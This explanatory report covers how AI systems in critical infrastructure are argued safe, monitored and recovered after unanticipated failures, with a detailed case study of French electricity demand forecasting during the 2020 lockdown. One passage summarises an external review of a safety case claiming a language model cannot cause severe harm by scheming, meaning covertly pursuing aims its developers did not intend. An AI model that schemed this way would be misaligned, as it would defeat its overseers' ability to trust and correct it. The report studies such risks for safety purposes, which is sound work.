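# Monitoring and recovery of AI systems in critical infrastructure when failures were not anticipated

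## Safety cases, unanticipated failures and the terms of recovery

Critical infrastructure means services whose loss harms large numbers of people within hours or days, such as electricity, payments, share trading and transport. Their operators use automated systems to balance power grids, send orders to stock exchanges, assign crews to aircraft and route deliveries. Much of this automation is conventional software, which follows rules that engineers wrote. Some of it contains learned models, whose behaviour comes from patterns in training data, so nobody can check that behaviour by reading the rules.

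Before an AI system enters service in critical infrastructure, its engineers usually have to argue that it is safe enough, and they build the argument around a list of possible failures. An unanticipated failure is a failure, or a combination of failures, missing from that list. When one happens, operators have to notice a problem that may have no alarm of its own, keep as much of the service running as they can, and restore the rest, often before anyone knows the cause.

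### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The idea is older than learned models. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces the definition in UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles, back to the defence standard Def Stan 00-56. That definition limits a safety case to the applications and operating environment that the safety case's writers specify in advance.

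Current heats an overhead power line, making it expand and sag towards the trees and roofs below, while wind cools it. A grid operator can set one cautious limit on the current for a whole season. A learned model that reads the weather along the route could instead set a new limit every few minutes and let more power through on windy days. The safety case for that model would start from a top claim, that the line always keeps its legal clearance from the ground. Narrower claims would support it: that in 999 hours out of 1,000 the model underestimates the wire's temperature by no more than 5°C, that a separate relay disconnects the line if the wire overheats anyway, and that the control room returns to the seasonal limit when the weather data stop. The seasonal limit is the fallback, the simpler system, rule or human procedure that takes over when nobody can trust the main system. Evidence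 would include two years of measured temperatures, test records for the relay and a control-room drill. The stated environment would be this line, these weather stations and the range of weather in the records.

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with evidence at the leaves. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, observe that low-level claims may fail fairly often without disaster, because margins and backup mechanisms stop the failures from spreading up the tree. For example, if the model's temperature estimate is wrong by 7°C on a cool night, nobody is hurt. But if the top claim fails, the whole safety case fails.

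### Why the list of hazards stays incomplete

A list of hazards covers only what its writers know about the system, and the system keeps changing after they finish. Suppose a farmer plants poplars beside the power line. The trees shelter the wire from the wind, but the nearest weather station still stands in the open, so the model still estimates that the wire is cool. This is an example of distribution shift, in which the data a model encounters changes and patterns it learned in training no longer hold. Distribution shift tends to cause silent degradation, in which a system's answers get worse but it still passes availability checks, which is a problem for any regulation that counts only outages.

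Failures caused by interactions between components are harder to foresee, because every component may be working correctly. Wind farms produce the most power on the days when the model sets the highest current limits, so neighbouring lines reach their raised limits together. When one of them trips, its load moves onto lines with no spare capacity. A safety case written for each line separately would not identify this hazard.

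A backup gives less protection when it shares dependencies with the system it backs up. If the model and the relay each miss one dangerous hour in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same hour once in a million. If the misses come from a faulty sensor that both rely on, both miss the same hours, and the figure is one in 1,000 again. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) reports this mistake in safety arguments for self-driving cars, where teams assumed without justification that different ways of perceiving the road would fail independently. The paper also describes teams that dismissed a fault as "unrealistic" without data. Its example is a lightning strike on a moving vehicle, which does happen. The paper asks that somebody assess the risk before dismissing it, not that the car be able to keep driving through a strike.

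Updates can also make a safety case's evidence out of date. The grid company retrains its model each spring, so last year's evidence describes the previous model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) states that evidence for version X guarantees nothing about version X + δ unless the developer controls changes and repeats the tests. The paper's infrastructure example involves conventional software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration update to a product already in wide use, and 8.5 million Windows computers crashed.

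More testing before deployment closes only part of the gap, because very low failure rates take too long to demonstrate. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently with probability p in each hour. The chance of seeing no failures over n hours is (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5% until n reaches roughly 3/p. To rule out a rate above one failure in a billion hours with 95% confidence, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of running a single unit. Barrett and colleagues say that systems that could cause severe harm are typically required to have a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹, and that no known method can demonstrate this by black-box testing alone. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that conditions in testing resemble those in service.

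Barrett and colleagues instead ask that a safety case state its own limits and that somebody maintain them. They reviewed Google DeepMind's published argument that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on it. Among other things, they objected to how long the conclusion was meant to hold. DeepMind assumed in its documentation that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, models developed before the next scheduled test would stay below the danger level too. But between tests, developers work to improve some of the same abilities that the argument relies on the model lacking, because those abilities also make the product more useful. The deployment environment was also vague, since "internal deployment" could mean a few research teams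 or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

The reviewers want developers to state a period of validity, the events that force a re-evaluation (a model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment), measurable boundaries, and a way to detect when the case no longer holds. Their verdict on DeepMind should be treated with caution, because they could not establish whether the company had used the document for a deployment decision or published it as research, they judged it by the stricter standard, and they had little contact with DeepMind. But the requirements about validity apply almost unchanged to infrastructure. For example, a line-rating model retrained every spring needs all of them.

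### Testing the argument while the system runs

A limit on a safety case's validity is useful only if somebody measures it, which engineers can do with safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, and a breach of the threshold shows that a particular claim in the safety case is false. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a principal contributor to UL 4600, worked out this definition with his colleague Aaron Kane. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) requires all three parts, the measurement, the threshold and the link to a claim. A camera's 1% miss rate is only a metric, because nobody can tell whether it is good enough without knowing what the other sensors catch. Cornering smoothness may have a threshold, but it is only a measure of comfort if no claim in the safety case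 depends on it.

For the power line, engineers could clamp a thermometer to the wire and count the hours in which it reads more than 5°C above the model's estimate. The claim allows one such hour in 1,000, or about 0.7 in a 30-day month, so a single bad hour is weak evidence against it. If bad hours were independent, five in one month would happen by chance about once in 1,100 months. They are not quite independent, because similar weather can last for hours or days, but after five the engineers should stop believing the claim. Koopman and Kane make the same allowance for vehicles. With a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be the one the budget allows, and only the history of the whole fleet can show whether the rate is over budget.

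This also distinguishes an indicator from a runtime monitor, which checks the system as it operates and signals when its inputs, outputs or assumptions leave set limits. A runtime monitor on the line would detect a dead weather station and switch to the seasonal limit within seconds. The indicator might take months to move, and the control room may have nothing to do immediately when it does. A breach shows the engineers that they missed something, such as the poplars, and that the argument needs repair.

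UL 4600 requires such indicators. According to Ratiu and colleagues, it does not allow developers to rely only on lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened. It also requires leading ones, such as the number of times a fail-safe activates unexpectedly. However, the standard applies to infrastructure only by analogy. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) refers to autonomous vehicles and other products that work without human supervision, but the scope clause of the standard itself, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), names vehicles. The standard also assumes that no human supervises normal driving, whereas a grid control room is staffed day and night.

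The method can miss unanticipated failures. Although a breached indicator means that a claim is false, a claim can be false without breaching any indicator, because engineers choose what to measure from the hazards they have thought of. Ratiu and colleagues acknowledge this, listing among the objections to their own argument that no set of indicators may be sufficient in an open world and that a warning may come too late for anyone to act on it. Their partial remedy is to monitor the indicators themselves, which is sensible but works only after a loss. If a loss occurs at the level of the whole system while every lower-level indicator still reads true, the indicators have missed a route to harm, and engineers should look for it.

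### Detecting, absorbing, recovering

Operators can be good at one part of handling a failure and bad at the others, so it pays to keep the parts separate. Detecting is finding out that something is wrong. Absorbing is keeping service up while it is wrong. Recovering is getting back to normal. One curve shows all of them. Let Q(t) be the share of normal service that customers receive at time t, so that Q = 1 on an ordinary day and Q = 0 in a total outage. Lost service is the area between the curve and 1:

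$$L = \int (1 - Q(t))\,dt$$

The unit is the service-hour, one hour of complete normal service. Suppose a failure cuts service to 40% for 2 hours, and service then recovers linearly over 4 hours. The loss is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 service-hours before recovery begins and half of 0.6 × 4, another 1.2, during recovery, for a total of 2.4. If a second failure cuts service to 80% for 5 hours, followed by a linear recovery over 2 hours, the loss is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 plus half of 0.2 × 2, or 1.2 service-hours. This is half the loss from the first failure, although the second lasts 7 hours rather than 6.

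For any outage of this shape, with depth d, a flat stretch of h hours and a climb of r hours, L = d(h + r/2). Shortening the flat stretch by an hour therefore reduces L by twice as much as shortening the climb by an hour. Slow detection increases L by lengthening the flat stretch, provided the operators could have begun repairs once they knew of the failure.

The measure has faults. It treats ten hours at 90% service as equal to one hour of blackout, although the blackout would be worse for a hospital. For some services the damage comes all at once, when the backup batteries run out. Financial regulation calls a limit of this kind an impact tolerance, meaning the longest or largest disruption to a service that a firm has decided must not be exceeded. Silent degradation can also go completely undetected by the measure. If an operator computes Q from the share of requests answered, wrong answers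 count as full service.

Matei and Zhenirovskyy (2026), in *Resilience Quantification and Its Support for Operational Resilience*, instead measure how much damage a system can take before it fails any of its requirements. They give each possible degradation a number from 0 (intact) to 1 (complete failure). The score is the volume of the region where every requirement is still met, as a share of all combinations of degradations. For example, if a substation has two transformers that can each carry 70% of peak load, and its only requirement is to carry the full peak, the score is about 16%. If each transformer can carry 100%, the score is 50%. Real systems have too many dimensions for this region to be drawn, so they train a classifier to find its boundary. On a model of a factory line with about 110 machines, the classifier sorted 90% of test points correctly after 2,561 training points, compared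 with 71% for a simpler method.

This is a useful complement to lost service because it describes the margin before anything has gone wrong. It has the same weakness as the hazard list for unanticipated failures, because somebody has to choose the axes and can't include one for a degradation that nobody thought of.

### Woods and graceful extensibility

Robustness, graceful degradation and adaptive capacity are different ways of coping with damage, though the terms are used interchangeably. Robustness is the ability to keep working through the kinds of disturbance the designers planned for. Graceful degradation is losing some performance or functions instead of failing completely, as when an airline's website stops showing seat maps but still sells tickets. Adaptive capacity is the ability of people and systems to change how they work when events go beyond what was planned for.

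David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, sorts the uses of "resilience" into four concepts in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future* (2015): rebound after a shock, robustness, graceful extensibility, and architectures that can keep adapting as conditions evolve. An organisation may have to trade one for another. The Energy Academic Group's note *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite power poles, which withstand more than wooden ones but cost more and make rebound harder.

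Graceful extensibility is Woods's term for the opposite of brittleness. Every system can handle only a limited range of events, because its resources are finite. A brittle system collapses quickly once events push it past that range. In Woods's *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch beyond the range by bringing in new resources, responses, relationships and priorities, as an emergency department does after a mass-casualty event. This response is unscripted, unlike graceful degradation, in which designers decide beforehand what to drop, such as the seat maps on an airline website.

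The quantity to watch is how close a system is to saturation, the point at which current demands have used up all its spare capacity. Suppose a control room's staff can manage 60 lines by hand, and a fault in the line-rating model leaves them managing 45. Customers notice nothing and Q is still 1. The staff could handle a storm that added 10 more lines, but 20 more would exceed their limit. The service curve would look the same if the staff were idle, which is a good reason to measure remaining capacity as well as delivered service.

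Woods describes three ways in which such systems break down. In decompensation, disturbances cascade faster than the organisation can respond, until it has no responses left. When groups work at cross-purposes, each does its own job well but makes another group's job harder. An organisation can also get stuck in outdated approaches, explaining away evidence that its understanding of the world is wrong. His example is the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, where managers under production pressure discounted signs that the system was operating well outside its boundaries.

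In a lecture to control engineers, Woods presented it as an empirical finding that systems are more brittle than their stakeholders realise, and that they fail less often than they otherwise would because staff fill the gaps. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, adds that this work is almost invisible, since a problem that somebody handles well looks like no problem. Managers then credit the plan and press harder for compliance with it, which discourages the initiative that was preventing failures. It follows, though Woods does not say so, that a company can replace the people who were catching its failures with automation and see no warning in its past record. The company must also have this capacity before a surprise occurs, because it cannot hire experienced dispatchers during a blackout.

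Woods draws on detailed case studies of emergency departments, shuttle mission control, military campaigns and the engineers who run large websites, and he calls the theory "emerging". There is a real danger of circularity, because one can call a system brittle just because it collapsed, or credit it with graceful extensibility just because it survived. The best defence is to measure saturation, which can be done before the event. Woods also holds that catching such failures is fundamentally human work. He wrote that in 2018, before anyone could try using language-model agents for automated recovery, in which software restores service without a human decision at each step.

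### When stopping is safe

Designers must decide in advance what a system does when its own checks or the people monitoring it indicate that it cannot be trusted. A fail-safe design moves to a state in which it can do no harm, which for most machines means stopping. A railway signal that detects a fault, for example, shows red. A fail-open design lets things through when the part that controls them fails, as when an electrically locked fire exit unlocks in a power cut. The term can mislead in infrastructure, because a valve that fails open keeps the water flowing, whereas a circuit breaker that opens cuts off the current. A fail-operational design keeps working after a fault, perhaps at a reduced level, usually because it has spare components. Aircraft flight controls are fail-operational because an aircraft in the air has no safe way to stop.

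The right design depends on who is harmed when the system stops. A train stopped at a red signal delays its passengers. A trading firm that cancels its orders and stops trading has mostly limited its own losses, but an exchange that stops leaves other people holding shares they cannot sell. On a power grid, stopping can itself be dangerous, because supply has to match demand at every moment. When the grid's frequency falls too far, protective equipment disconnects a generator to prevent damage to it. The remaining generators must then make up the missing power, the frequency falls further, and more of them disconnect. The region loses power even though the protective equipment on each generator worked correctly.

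Whether a fallback is safe also depends on scale. If one line falls back to its seasonal limit, the effect on the grid is small. If a bad model update sends 300 lines back to their seasonal limits on a hot evening, there may not be enough capacity left to meet demand. Ratiu and colleagues describe a range of responses to a breached indicator, from lowering speeds, through keeping vehicles out of certain areas, to grounding the whole fleet. Grounding is the safest of these for a carmaker's test vehicles, but it would be an outage for a city that depended on them. Similarly, having a driverless taxi stop and ask a remote employee for help is safe as long as there are enough employees to answer and the car is not blocking the road.

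An emergency stop must also work when the system it stops has failed. Koopman, Kane and Black report a design in which the emergency button in a test vehicle sent its signal to the main autonomy computer, so a fault in that computer could prevent the supervisor from switching it off. They count this as a single point of failure. Operators of much larger systems make the same mistake when their tools for repairing a broken network depend on that same network.

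### The state of the evidence

Few public investigations of infrastructure failures exist, and fewer still name a learned model as the cause, so most knowledge about recovery from unanticipated failure comes from conventional automation. Its lessons about overloaded staff, shared dependencies and badly placed off-switches carry over, because these problems can arise whether engineers wrote the rules or a model learned them. Its lessons about detection carry over less well, because conventional software more often fails in ways that someone can trace to a line of code, while a learned model may only drift.

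Operators write many of the accounts of their own failures because they hold the logs. Barrett and colleagues warn that developers who write their own safety cases are subject to confirmation bias and conflicted incentives, and the same pressures apply to a company explaining its own outage to customers. Such reports tend to be strong on the sequence of technical events, which outsiders can partly check against what they observed, and weaker on what staff knew and when. Experiments in simulated grids and computer systems avoid that problem and can be repeated, but the experimenter chooses the faults, so they are unexpected only for the system under test.

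Selection also distorts the record. Woods notes that organisations usually reserve their limited resources for events that caused, or nearly caused, serious losses. When a dispatcher spots an odd reading and switches the model off, nobody writes a report. Published cases therefore show a good deal about how recovery fails, but much less about how often it succeeds or what successful recoveries relied on.

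## Demand forecasting when the 2020 lockdowns changed behaviour

In March 2020, lockdown changed how France used electricity within about a week. The models that forecast French demand had learned from years of records how consumption follows the calendar and the weather. No component broke and the forecasts still arrived on time, but their errors more than tripled. This was distribution shift with silent degradation in learned models that a power system depends on. Researchers have replayed the episode several times because French demand data are public.

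### What a forecast error costs

Grids can store only a small share of the electricity customers use, so someone has to schedule power stations before the demand appears. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey, 2026) explains that electricity suppliers mostly need forecasts a day ahead, for trading, while the grid operator also needs forecasts from a few minutes to a few hours ahead. If the forecast is too low, the operator has to find more power at short notice, and if it is too high, some stations have to cut their output. The operator pays for reserves to cover both cases. These are plants, batteries or customers standing by to change what they produce or consume.

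Past forecast errors largely determine how much reserve an operator buys. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, sizes its fastest balancing reserve to the 95th percentile of forecast errors in the same month of the previous two years (ERCOT, 2025). *Recommendation regarding 2026 ERCOT Methodologies for Determining Minimum Ancillary Service Requirement* (Mago, 2025) shows the upward half of that reserve increasing by 81 MW, or 18%, because errors within the hour had grown.

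Slower reserves, which respond within 10 or 30 minutes, are larger and more contentious. ERCOT proposed an average of 5.1 GW for 2026, partly to cover errors in forecasts made six hours ahead. The Texas market's independent monitor calculated that 2.1 GW would keep the chance of cutting off customers in a given year to one in ten, and that the six-hour horizon alone added 1.2 GW. Mago answered that a three-hour horizon would force ERCOT to order more power stations to start up outside the market.

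Rules that set reserves from past forecast errors assume that next year's errors will resemble last year's. When behaviour shifts, the forecast gets worse and the reserve meant to cover its errors is too small.

### France in March 2020

The French lockdown began at midday on Tuesday 17 March. Over the first two weeks, demand was 15–20% below that of a typical March, and weekday demand resembled that of a public holiday, according to figures from the grid operator RTE cited by Degremont and Beeker (2020). Enedis, which runs most of the local distribution network, compared actual demand with its forecast for a normal period. It estimated that demand fell by about 20% among small and medium-sized firms but did not fall among households and the smallest businesses combined, because people used more electricity at home. The gap between actual and forecast demand widened through the first week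 and then settled.

The most useful study of the forecasting failure is *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020), by three researchers at the electricity company EDF. They used RTE's half-hourly demand data from January 2012 to 7 June 2020. They trained their models on the data up to August 2019 and tested them on three later periods: the autumn and winter before lockdown, the month from 16 March (when behaviour had already begun to change), and the seven and a half weeks after that. They used recorded temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so their errors are probably smaller than an operator's would have been.

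The researchers started with a generalised additive model (GAM), the type EDF relied on most. A GAM adds up separate effects, such as a curve for temperature, a curve for the time of year and a level for each day of the week, all estimated from data. The researchers fitted 48, one for each half-hour of the day. These models normally forecast French demand with an error of about 1%. In the first weeks of lockdown the error rose to about 5%, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand.

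The model failed badly even though its inputs included demand from the day before and the week before, because it had also learned how demand usually changes from one day to the next. Monday's demand is normally well above Sunday's, so the model scaled up Sunday's figure to predict Monday's. Under lockdown every day resembled a Saturday and demand rose less from Sunday to Monday, but the model kept predicting the usual rise. When the researchers later refitted the model to lockdown data, the weights on the previous day's demand changed most, falling for working days (especially Monday) and rising for Saturday.

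The model's typical error (the root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight) was 1,085 MW before lockdown and 2,961 MW in the first month of lockdown. If France had sized a day-ahead reserve by the Texan 95th-percentile rule, the pre-lockdown error would have implied a reserve of about 1,800 MW, assuming normally distributed errors. A typical error in the first month of lockdown would have exhausted that reserve. In practice, operators revise forecasts during the day, which reduces the problem but leaves them less time to act.

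### Noticing a shift that nobody announces

Nobody needed statistics to notice a lockdown. But factories also close one at a time, and households add solar panels without telling the grid operator. Since one bad forecast proves little, a drift detector accumulates evidence over several days. A common design is the cumulative-sum test. Let $e_t$ be the forecast error on day t, and σ the typical error from a period when the model was working. Starting from zero, compute each day

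$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \frac{|e_t|}{\sigma} - k\right)$$

and raise an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k subtracts a normal amount of error, and the zero floor stops a run of good days from building up credit that would delay a later alarm.

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, errors of 3σ add 2.5 a day to S, which exceeds h and triggers the alarm on day 3. Errors of 1σ add only 0.5 a day and trigger it on day 11. In the first two days of the French lockdown, the standard GAM's typical error was 3,005 MW, about 2.8 times its earlier level. At that rate, the test would have raised the alarm on 18 March, counting 16 March as day 1.

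With these settings, however, the test is nearly useless because it raises frequent false alarms. If ordinary errors are normally distributed, |e|/σ averages about 0.8, which is above the allowance of 0.5, so S climbs by about 0.3 on an average day and crosses the threshold every two or three weeks. The usual fix is to drop the absolute value and keep two sums, one for forecasts that are too high and one for forecasts that are too low. Random errors then mostly cancel, while a lasting bias of 3σ or 1σ still triggers the alarm on day 3 or day 11, respectively. If errors are independent, the two sums together give a false alarm about once in 465 days. Real forecast errors tend to run in streaks, so false alarms would be more frequent.

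The choice of σ matters just as much. If engineers recompute it every week from recent errors, σ grows along with the errors and the alarm may never sound. A σ that starts too large has the same effect. *AdaptLSTM* (Miao, Yang and Cai, 2026) reports that three classical drift detectors never triggered on the errors of models that forecast demand for cloud computing. One of them, the Page-Hinkley test, is closely related to the cumulative sum. The paper's own detector takes its threshold from a validation period and fired 42 times in 301 steps. Updating the model only when it fired recovered 54% of the benefit of constant updating on one dataset and 96% on a more volatile one, in both cases with a fifth of the computation. The detector was designed to save computation, so these figures do not show how many of the 42 alarms marked a real change.

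### Correcting the forecast one day at a time

When an alarm goes off, the model no longer fits and engineers have too little new data to train another. They can instead use online adaptation, in which the model stays in service and software adjusts it after each new observation.

The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, shows how this works. Suppose the old forecast is right except for a scale factor θ, so that θ = 1 means no correction and θ = 0.85 means demand is 15% lower than forecast. The filter keeps an estimate of θ and a variance P, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. Each day brings an observed ratio y of actual to forecast demand, with noise of variance R. The update is

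$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + K(y-\theta), \qquad P \leftarrow (1-K)P + Q$$

The gain K is the share of the forecast error that the filter attributes to a real change in θ. The process noise Q is the engineers' assumption about how much θ can change from one day to the next.

Suppose θ starts at 1, P = R = 0.01, and the observed ratio is 0.85. The gain is 0.5, so the first update moves θ halfway to the observed ratio, to 0.925. If Q = 0, P falls to 0.005, the next gain is one third, and a second ratio of 0.85 brings θ to 0.90. If Q = 0.01, P rises to 0.015, the next gain is 0.6, and the same ratio brings θ to 0.88.

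The difference looks small after two days but becomes very large later. With Q = 0, the filter averages everything it has received since it started, so each new day counts for less. After a year of normal demand, it would need another year of lockdown to move its estimate of θ halfway to 0.85, and the operator would have biased forecasts for months. With Q = 0.01, the gain settles at about 0.62, and the filter closes most of any gap within two days. However, 62% of each day's random noise also enters the estimate. If θ is constant, the filter's forecast errors will be about 20% larger than those of a filter that had settled on the right value.

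Obst and colleagues used the same filter with a separate multiplier for each effect in the GAM. The table gives their average error as a share of demand and their typical error in megawatts.

| Method | 1 Sept 2019 – 15 March 2020 | 16 March – 15 April | 16 April – 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GAM | 1.39% (1,085 MW) | 4.83% (2,961 MW) | 3.12% (1,753 MW) |
| Kalman filter, Q = 0 | 1.38% (1,077 MW) | 4.81% (2,923 MW) | 2.85% (1,588 MW) |
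| Kalman filter, Q above 0 | 1.26% (979 MW) | 3.66% (2,351 MW) | 1.89% (1,002 MW) |
| Same filter, break date set by hand | – | 2.73% (1,902 MW) | 1.62% (854 MW) |
| GAM refitted daily to new data | – | 2.78% (1,917 MW) | 1.80% (938 MW) |
| GAM with Italian correction | – | 4.11% (2,364 MW) | 6.09% (2,713 MW) |
| Weighted mixture of 12 methods | 1.28% (1,005 MW) | 2.54% (1,636 MW) | 1.49% (766 MW) |

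With Q = 0 the filter barely helped in the first month, as the arithmetic suggests. For the fourth row, the researchers raised Q enormously for a single day, at the start of the lockdown, and then put it back. In the scale-factor example, setting Q to 1 for one day would make the next gain about 0.99, so θ would jump almost all the way to the new level and the filter would then settle down again. The one-day increase cut the first month's error from 3.66% to 2.73%. The total improvement over the standard GAM was 2.1 percentage points, of which 0.9 came from a date that a person had entered.

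Even that filter did poorly at the start, when it had almost no lockdown data. Its typical error over the first two days was 2,674 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the unadapted model. Italy had locked down a week earlier, so the researchers measured how the lockdown had changed an Italian demand model and applied the same changes, scaled up, to the French one. With this correction, the typical error over the same two days was 1,984 MW. By the second month, the correction was making the forecasts worse because Italian consumption recovered faster than French.

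The mixture gave more weight to methods that had recently been accurate. One of its methods treated every day as a Saturday. It was very inaccurate by itself, with a typical error of 3,970 MW in the first month, but its forecasts were too low when the others were too high, and including it cut the mixture's error from 2,014 to 1,636 MW.

These are good results, but the researchers had the benefit of hindsight. They added the Saturday model after seeing that lockdown days looked like Saturdays, and they added several other methods to the mixture on the day lockdown began. An operator on 16 March had none of this ready. In megawatts, the last column also makes adaptation look slightly more successful than it was. The filter's error of 854 MW is below its pre-lockdown level, but France uses less electricity in May than in winter, and the error was still higher than before as a share of demand.

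### Research and practice since

A method that needs someone to supply the date of a shift won't help with an unanticipated one. The underlying difficulty is choosing the noise variances, which *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (2023) still calls the unsolved issue for models of this kind. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (Wang, Goude and Yao, 2026) avoids this choice by running 16 correction models side by side, most of which forget old data at different speeds, with nominal memories from 20 to 5,000 days. An outer rule keeps shifting weight towards the forecasts with the smallest recent errors, and the pool also includes the uncorrected forecasts.

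The method was tested on French daily electricity demand from 2019 to January 2021 without being given any lockdown dates. During the 56 days of lockdown, its typical error was 1,086 MW, compared with 2,453 MW for a weighted mixture of uncorrected forecasts and 3,201 MW for a fixed generalised additive model. A modern tabular model that also received an index of government restrictions had an error of 1,133 MW. No single memory length would have done as well throughout. In hindsight, the best length was about 1,000 days before lockdown, 44 days during it and over 3,000 days afterwards.

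This is the best evidence so far that a forecaster can adapt to a shift without anyone announcing it, but it comes from one country and one well-known shock. The error during the lockdown was still 1.7 times the error before it. Wang and colleagues gained less than 0.5% on two datasets from outside the power sector, because the underlying forecasts all made nearly the same mistakes and combining them differently could help little.

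Research on less dramatic conditions has also continued. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (2023) applies the same Kalman variants to France's energy crisis of 2022. Zaballa, Álvarez and Mazuelas (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-task Learning for Probabilistic Load Forecasting*, adapt forecasts for several regions or buildings at once, so that data from one can improve forecasts for the others. de Vilmarest and colleagues, who include RTE and Enedis staff, feed an adaptive GAM with three weather forecasts instead of one. For 2024, this reduced the typical day-ahead error to 961 MW, from 1,004 MW with the French weather service's forecast alone. Disagreement between the weather forecasts was also a useful warning that the demand forecast was less certain than usual. The team tested the method on past data and does not claim that RTE uses it.

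When grid operators publicly describe their own use of machine learning, they often focus on reserves. *Dynamic reserve* (2026) describes how MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, uses learned models to forecast how uncertain the coming hours are and sets reserve requirements to match. Britain's operator, NESO, has prototyped something similar. Its *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* reports that the project delivered software that can run and retrain several such models, and NESO wants a follow-up project to make separate predictions for different parts of the country. In Texas, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists a forecasting tool for batteries and large flexible loads among its current uses, but treats better demand forecasting mostly as an opportunity. Operators may be this cautious partly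 because a model that someone retrains and checks is easier to defend in a safety case than one that changes every day.

### Instacart's empty shelves

A learned model in grocery delivery failed in the same weeks, for much the same reason. Instacart, which sends shoppers to supermarkets to collect customers' orders, uses a model to predict whether each product will be on the shelf. In mid-March 2020, customers emptied the shelves of toilet paper, hand sanitiser and eggs. Vanian (2020) reports in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that the measure the company used to evaluate its predictions dropped from 93% to 61%, which alerted its engineers.

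Instacart's engineers trained the model on a shorter window of recent data. Vanian reports that the window went from several weeks to at most ten days, while in *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, the company's technology chief describes a cut from 30 days to one week and sometimes three days. Shortening the window has an effect similar to raising Q. Five days after a shift, five-sixths of the data in a 30-day window still predates it, while a three-day window contains only newer data. But the three-day window has a tenth of the observations, so random error in an estimate for any one product is about three times as large. The engineers also retuned the model and ran it every hour. By June the measure was back to about 85%.

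It is hard to know how much of that recovery to credit to the engineers. Vanian describes the measure loosely, as evaluating how many items shoppers find, and Instacart separately reports a drop of nearly 30% in ordered items being found. If the two figures overlap, empty shelves caused part of the fall, and supermarkets restocking caused part of the recovery. Instacart also began letting retailers send in their purchase limits and labelling products in the app that were likely to be missing. These changes outside the model would have made the service less annoying even if the predictions had stayed bad.

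### When online adaptation is dangerous

On its first day, a metering fault can produce the same demand reading as a lockdown. Suppose a communications failure removes one region from the national total, which then reads 15% low. A filter with a gain of 0.62 would lower its next forecast by 9%, leaving about 4,600 MW unscheduled on a day when customers use 50,000 MW. A frozen model would be affected only if one of its inputs used the false reading. Engineers can limit how far θ moves in a day, but with a limit of 2 percentage points, the filter would take eight days to respond fully to a real 15% fall. It is better to check the reading independently before it reaches the filter, for instance by comparing metered demand with total generation and imports.

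Corrupted inputs can go unnoticed for a long time. ERCOT's *Discrepancy from 2026 Ancillary Services Methodology* (2026), a notice of 27 July, discloses that the model used to set that year's slower reserves had processed forecast-error data wrongly and also had faults in its optimisation, which made the requirement about 3,700 MW too low in an average hour. This model did not adapt online, and the mistakes were ERCOT's own. But it had underestimated uncertainty since the start of the year, while luck and spare capacity, including new batteries, prevented the reliability problems that would have exposed the error. ERCOT left the August quantities unchanged and relied on checks closer to real time, then raised one reserve from September in a limited number of mostly overnight hours (ERCOT, 2026).

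A brief shock can cause forecast errors after it ends, even when the data are correct. If a storm or a strike cuts demand by 15% for one day, the same filter starts the next day 9% too low and the day after that 3.5% too low, whereas the frozen model would be wrong only on the day of the shock. *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change* (2026) warns that online methods can be unreliable in extreme events, because informative samples are scarce, the true values may arrive late and rapid updates can be unstable. Operators know the date of a strike in advance, so they can exclude that day from the update. They can't do this when nobody knows how long a shock will last, as was the case with the lockdown on 17 March 2020.

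Feedback is harder to spot, because the model's own output changes the data. For example, a forecast of a very high evening peak might lead the operator to pay factories to shut down for two hours. Demand then comes in low, and the filter adjusts as if the forecast had been too high. After a few such evenings it predicts a modest peak, the operator doesn't pay the factories to shut down, and the full peak arrives. The remedy is to record the intervention and give it to the model as an input. The French model of de Vilmarest and colleagues does this for one kind of intervention, with a variable for the price signal that some consumers receive. At Instacart, if the app hides yeast from search results because the model predicts that there is none, fewer people order yeast, fewer shoppers look for it, and the model may never get the data showing that it is back. The company would have to keep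 offering yeast to a few customers to find out. The feedback would be even more direct for software that acts on the grid itself, such as the AI agents that operate simulated power grids.

Adaptation can also hide the shift that made it necessary. Once θ has settled at 0.85, forecast errors return to normal and the cumulative sum falls back towards zero, although the original model is still 15% wrong. Nobody has tested the corrected model in conditions such as a heatwave, when the error may differ from 15%. Engineers should therefore set an alarm on θ and keep the original, frozen model running alongside the adaptive one. Enedis could measure the effect of the lockdown because it still had a forecast of what a normal week would have looked like.

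## AI agents that operate simulated power grids

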